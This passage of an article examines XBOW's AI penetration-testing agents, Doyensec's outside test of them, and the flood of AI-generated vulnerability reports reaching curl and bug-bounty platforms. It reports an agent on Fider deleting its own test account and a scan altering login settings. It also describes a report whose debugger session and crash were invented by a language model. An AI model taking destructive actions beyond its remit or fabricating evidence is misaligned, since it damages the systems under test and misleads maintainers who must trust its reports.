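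XBOW could not log in as several users at the time, and its support staff recommended using one administrator account, so the agents may have missed flaws that let one user do what only another should be able to do. The test also supports Waisman's insistence that agents must attack safely. On Fider, an agent deleted its own test account and the scan changed the login settings, so Doyensec had to block parts of the application and restart.

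Doyensec agreed with 68 percent of XBOW's severity ratings for true findings and 69 percent of Aikido's. It lowered most of the ratings it changed, including three of XBOW's that went from medium to informational. The researchers changed severities more often than they rejected findings, as one would expect if proving that a flaw exists is easier than judging its consequences.

Doyensec had chosen XBOW partly to learn how much manual checking went on behind the scenes, but could not find out. XBOW's Photoview report arrived on the day the test ended, but the Fider report took five more days and gave inconsistent totals for its findings. Carettoni and Trummer could not tell whether the software had miscounted or a person had edited the report. Even this outside test may therefore have measured a mix of automated and human work.

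### What Waisman leaves to people

When theCUBE asked in 2026 what would be left for humans, Waisman answered "strategy", meaning that people would direct the testing and decide where to look next. He also thought language models could not fully replace human hackers' creativity, and proposed leaving the "low hanging fruits" to the models. In his August 2025 post, he had assigned people "the application-specific bugs that matter most" and new kinds of vulnerability.

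This comes close to what XBOW's critics said about its limits, but Waisman does not treat the boundary as fixed. According to the summary of his SC Media interview, he said newer models are starting to find business-logic and authorisation flaws. If that continues, AI will take on more of the work of finding application-specific flaws, and XBOW will need a reliable way to check them.

None of these jobs involves reading each finding before it goes out. The only reason Waisman has given for the review on HackerOne is that the platform's policy requires it. He told theCUBE that validating vulnerabilities was his team's most important work, but he was talking about the automated validators, and he described no human step between validator and customer. He appears to think that good validators make the review unnecessary.

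HackerOne may come to agree. Its rules do not allow AI bug hunters to work fully autonomously "yet", and its *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* describes plans for its own validators, since not everyone who builds an AI bug hunter will have good ones. Other companies keep the human check by choice. Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity's *AI-Augmented Pentesting*, which advertises a service built on XBOW, promises expert supervision and a senior reviewer on every test.

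How much a human reviewer adds probably depends on the type of flaw. The reviewer may have little left to do when a planted canary has already proved a break-in. When an AI model makes the final judgment and nobody at the company reads the findings before they are reported, the customer has to catch any mistakes.

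## Poor AI-generated reports to bounty programs and open-source maintainers

XBOW's customers ask for a test and expect to read its findings. Bounty programs and open-source maintainers also have to deal with reports from anyone who can prompt a language model. Since 2025 many of them have complained about AI slop, meaning plausible but worthless reports that a model wrote and nobody checked.

Waisman does not appear to have commented publicly on poor AI-generated reports or on the maintainers who receive them. He came closest in his June 2025 post for XBOW, where he wrote that tools flagging dozens of irrelevant issues "often create more work than they save".

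XBOW has been more direct, calling the problem "The Noise Paradox" in its notice for the June 2026 dinner with Waisman and offering to explain "why more findings don't equal more security". A 2026 post on the company's blog is titled "The AI Vulnerability Flood: Beating Alert Fatigue with Validation". In a white paper, *Autonomous Pentesting at Machine Speed, Without False Positives*, XBOW contrasts its product with AI-only tools that "can hallucinate even more" than older scanners. All this is advertising to companies that might buy validated findings. The volunteers who maintain free software have no validator to sell, so their accounts are better evidence of the problem.

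### What recipients saw

The most detailed account comes from curl, a free tool and library that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. The project began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019 and had paid more than $90,000 for reports of 81 real flaws by July 2025. But Daniel Stenberg (2025), curl's lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that only about 5 percent of that year's submissions were real vulnerabilities and about 20 percent were AI slop.

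Recognisable AI slop does not by itself explain such a low share. Without it, the share of real vulnerabilities among curl's reports would have been about 6 percent instead of 5. Stenberg also complained of more "human slop", though he suspected that AI had a part in many of those reports too.

By early 2026, Stenberg estimated that one report in 20 or 30 was real, down from one in six, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026). He gave this rough figure in a talk, but it fits the July count. curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January.

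Nextcloud, which makes software for storing and sharing files, still offered up to $10,000 per flaw in mid-April 2026. On April 22, it announced that it had "temporarily suspended" payments because of the large number of illegitimate AI-generated reports. It did not say how many it had received.

In a post about changes it made in March 2026, Bugcrowd wrote that its triage queue had grown by 334 percent in three weeks, almost entirely because of low-quality submissions. This figure describes the backlog, which can grow much faster than the number of reports coming in. For example, if a platform closes 100 reports a day and receives 110, a queue of 63 will reach 273 in three weeks, about the same growth as Bugcrowd's.

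Intigriti, another bounty platform, found no fall in quality. Jenkins (2026), its head of product, wrote in *Common AI misconceptions debugged!* that submissions grew by 328 percent from 2022 to 2025. The share it accepted as valid dipped in 2024 and then held steady from the start of 2025. Jenkins acknowledged that the submission data could not prove that AI caused the growth.

These findings are compatible with curl's, because a platform-wide average can stay level while one famous project gets far more than its share of bad reports. Even if the share of valid reports stays the same, the number of invalid ones grows with volume. Suppose 30 percent of reports are valid and a platform goes from 1,000 reports to 4,280, which is Intigriti's rate of growth. The number of invalid reports that someone has to close then rises from 700 to about 3,000.

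### What each real flaw costs to find

In Axios's *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, said that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and that some now get hundreds at once. He estimated that each report takes two to eight hours of work, which no one has budgeted for. The more of these reports are false, the more time maintainers spend for each real flaw they find.

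| Share of reports that are real | Reports read per real flaw | Review time per real flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 40 to 160 hours |
| 15% | 6.7 | 13 to 53 hours |
| 95% | 1.05 | 2 to 8 hours |

Robinson's estimate of the hours was rough, but it is close to what Stenberg described in 2025. Three or four members of curl's security team looked at each report, and each member spent between half an hour and three hours on it, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. Some of the team had only about three hours a week for curl.

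The table assumes that every report takes equally long to assess, which is probably wrong. In slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg noted that better reports take more time. If a false report takes half an hour to dismiss and a real one takes eight hours to assess, then at 5 percent valid each real flaw takes 17.5 hours of work, rather than the 160 it would take if every report needed eight hours. Filtering out all the false reports would save 9.5 of those 17.5 hours. Filtering saves the most time when false reports are convincing enough to need a full investigation.

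Sending such reports costs very little. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours, which Contrast priced at $128,000.

### The faked debugger session

In May 2025, curl received a report of a new exploit in its handling of HTTP/3, the latest version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. The report included a proof of concept, a description of the test environment and output from a debugger, a program that shows what other software is doing as it runs. Stenberg said in an early 2026 talk that the report had looked legitimate and that he had wasted far too much time on it. The function it named did not exist in curl, the crash it described had not happened, and the debugger output, including the contents of the processor's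 registers, was invented.

The report appeared to contain proof but had no working exploit. A language model can make up the output of a test as easily as it can write the claim, so an attached proof of concept is weak evidence until something other than the reporter's model has run it. XBOW's validators meet this condition because they rerun the exploit themselves.

Several recipients of vulnerability reports now ask for proof. GitHub wants a working proof of concept that shows a concrete effect on security, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, gives low priority to reports without a proof of concept. In *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), it also asks reporters to have a person review the finding, the demonstration and the proposed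 fix before sending them.

Nextcloud asks reporters for screenshots to show that they reproduced the problem, but a screenshot is about as easy to fake as a debugger session. Nextcloud already had this rule on April 13, the week before it suspended payments.

Making a real demonstration has also become easier. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by October 2026, AI-assisted reports to curl often came with good reproducers (code or steps that trigger the problem). These once took reporters a lot of work, he wrote, but now took "just a prompt or two". Requiring a demonstration therefore no longer deters many people from sending reports, but it gives the recipient something to run.

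### Checking by the sender or by the recipient

Waisman wants senders to check their findings before reporting them. The sender already has the target running and knows what the agent did, so checking usually takes them less work than it would take the recipient. This arrangement works for XBOW's customers because XBOW loses business if its findings are wrong.

People who send poor AI-generated reports have much less reason to check their findings, because they bear none of the consequences of a false report. Robinson said many reporters now lack the knowledge to answer maintainers' questions about their own findings, and some let agents submit reports with no human involved. A maintainer who receives a report from a stranger also cannot tell whether a validator approved it or a model merely wrote that one had.

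Recipients have tried to discourage bad reports. HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation score when a program closes a report as not applicable, but Stenberg found this a weak threat because a banned user can open a new account the next week. He also added a question about AI use to the submission form, but according to Brockmeier, reporters answered it honestly in only the first few reports.

Bugcrowd's rules are stricter. It permanently bans people who mass-produce submissions. After ten invalid reports in a row, it suspends an account for 30 days and requires proof of identity, which makes it harder to return under another name. But by Robinson's estimate, reviewing those ten reports could have taken 20 to 80 hours by then. Bugcrowd considers validation before submission more important than these penalties, and argues that a report should not take up human attention unless it has a reproducible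 proof of concept and an automated check can validate it.

Ending payments removes a motive for sending poor reports, although it may also drive away skilled researchers. A few days after curl stopped paying, Stenberg posted that it "may not make much difference". By April, curl's slop reports had nearly disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he listed 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, whose developers told him in an informal poll that they were also getting more and better reports. Better AI tools therefore probably explain much of the change at curl.

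The platforms also offer automated help to the people who read reports. In *Best Practices for Getting Ahead of AI Slop with Exposure Management*, HackerOne recommends relying less on manual validation and says that most of its programs use its AI agents. Intigriti has a tool that suggests which reports look invalid and leaves the decision to a person. Checking reports when they arrive covers every report, but it can also reject real flaws. One maintainer, writing in the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, describes using an agent to assess reports and repeatedly challenging its conclusions. After letting through too many false positives, this maintainer now sets a much higher threshold, which may exclude real flaws that are poorly explained.

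### Too many true reports

In May 2026, GitHub was still getting many reports that showed no real effect on security. At curl, however, the main complaint has moved from false reports to the number of true ones. Stenberg wrote in October that invented reports had been "practically gone" since spring, and that the new problem was much harder.

Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of April 18, 2026 that 15 to 16 percent of reports to curl were real vulnerabilities, about the level before AI, and that a new report arrived every 20 hours on average. Finding each real flaw therefore took about a third as much reading as in mid-2025. But curl was getting about eight reports a week instead of two, so by Robinson's estimate the weekly work had risen from 4–16 hours to 17–67 hours.

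The problem got worse in the autumn, with about ten reports a day arriving for several days in October, according to Stenberg's email of October 24, 2026. That month, curl decided to have people report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) describes this as a survival measure for maintainers close to their limit. He accepted that public reporting would give attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws.

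curl also joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On November 5, Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

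The last of these had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 findings, or 91 percent, identified something worth fixing. curl confirmed 11 percent of the findings as vulnerabilities. It had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, so it might have confirmed more a year earlier.

Waisman asks whether an attacker can use a flaw to get in, which is a stricter test than a reproducer showing that the software misbehaves. It would probably have kept many of the 36 ordinary bugs from being reported as security issues. The test is hard to apply to a library such as curl, though, because the damage depends on the program that uses the library. Stenberg complains that AI models find odd combinations of curl's options that cause trouble in a test but that real programs are unlikely to use.

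Tests of this kind can confirm bugs, but people are still needed to fix them. Two weeks after Anthropic's email, 11 of the bugs were still waiting to be fixed. The reports often included patches, a few of which were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix.

Fixes may lag behind findings in other projects too. Anthropic reported more than 500 validated vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in open-source software, and gave three as examples. As the security consultancy SRLabs recounts in *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, Joe Malcolm wrote to the oss-security mailing list in February 2026 that none of the three seemed to have a CVE identifier and that fixes for two did not appear in any release. He suggested that the maintainers might not consider the flaws significant, and asked whether the other findings followed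 the same pattern.

SRLabs argues that a finding reduces risk only after maintainers accept it, merge and release a fix, and users install the new version. Validating a finding before reporting it helps with acceptance. It does not prevent duplicates, which made up nearly a quarter of XBOW's decided reports on HackerOne. Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, complained in May 2026 that different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools, and asked anyone who used AI to send a patch as well.

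Some senders already sort their findings and include patches. In September 2026, the security company Aisle gave curl a list of 160 problems it had labelled as non-vulnerabilities, many with patches. Stenberg explained in his email of September 25, 2026 that the maintainers could fix them in any order and with no deadline. Public reporting has also brought in help. By late November, curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record, and volunteers were fixing bugs, often with code written with AI. Stenberg added in his email of November 21, 2026 that he now spends more of his time reviewing their work.

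On December 5, curl had 19 confirmed vulnerabilities to publish with its next release, due four days later. Anthropic had just sent 25 more findings, all low severity, and Stenberg wrote in that day's email that the team would not look at them until after the release.
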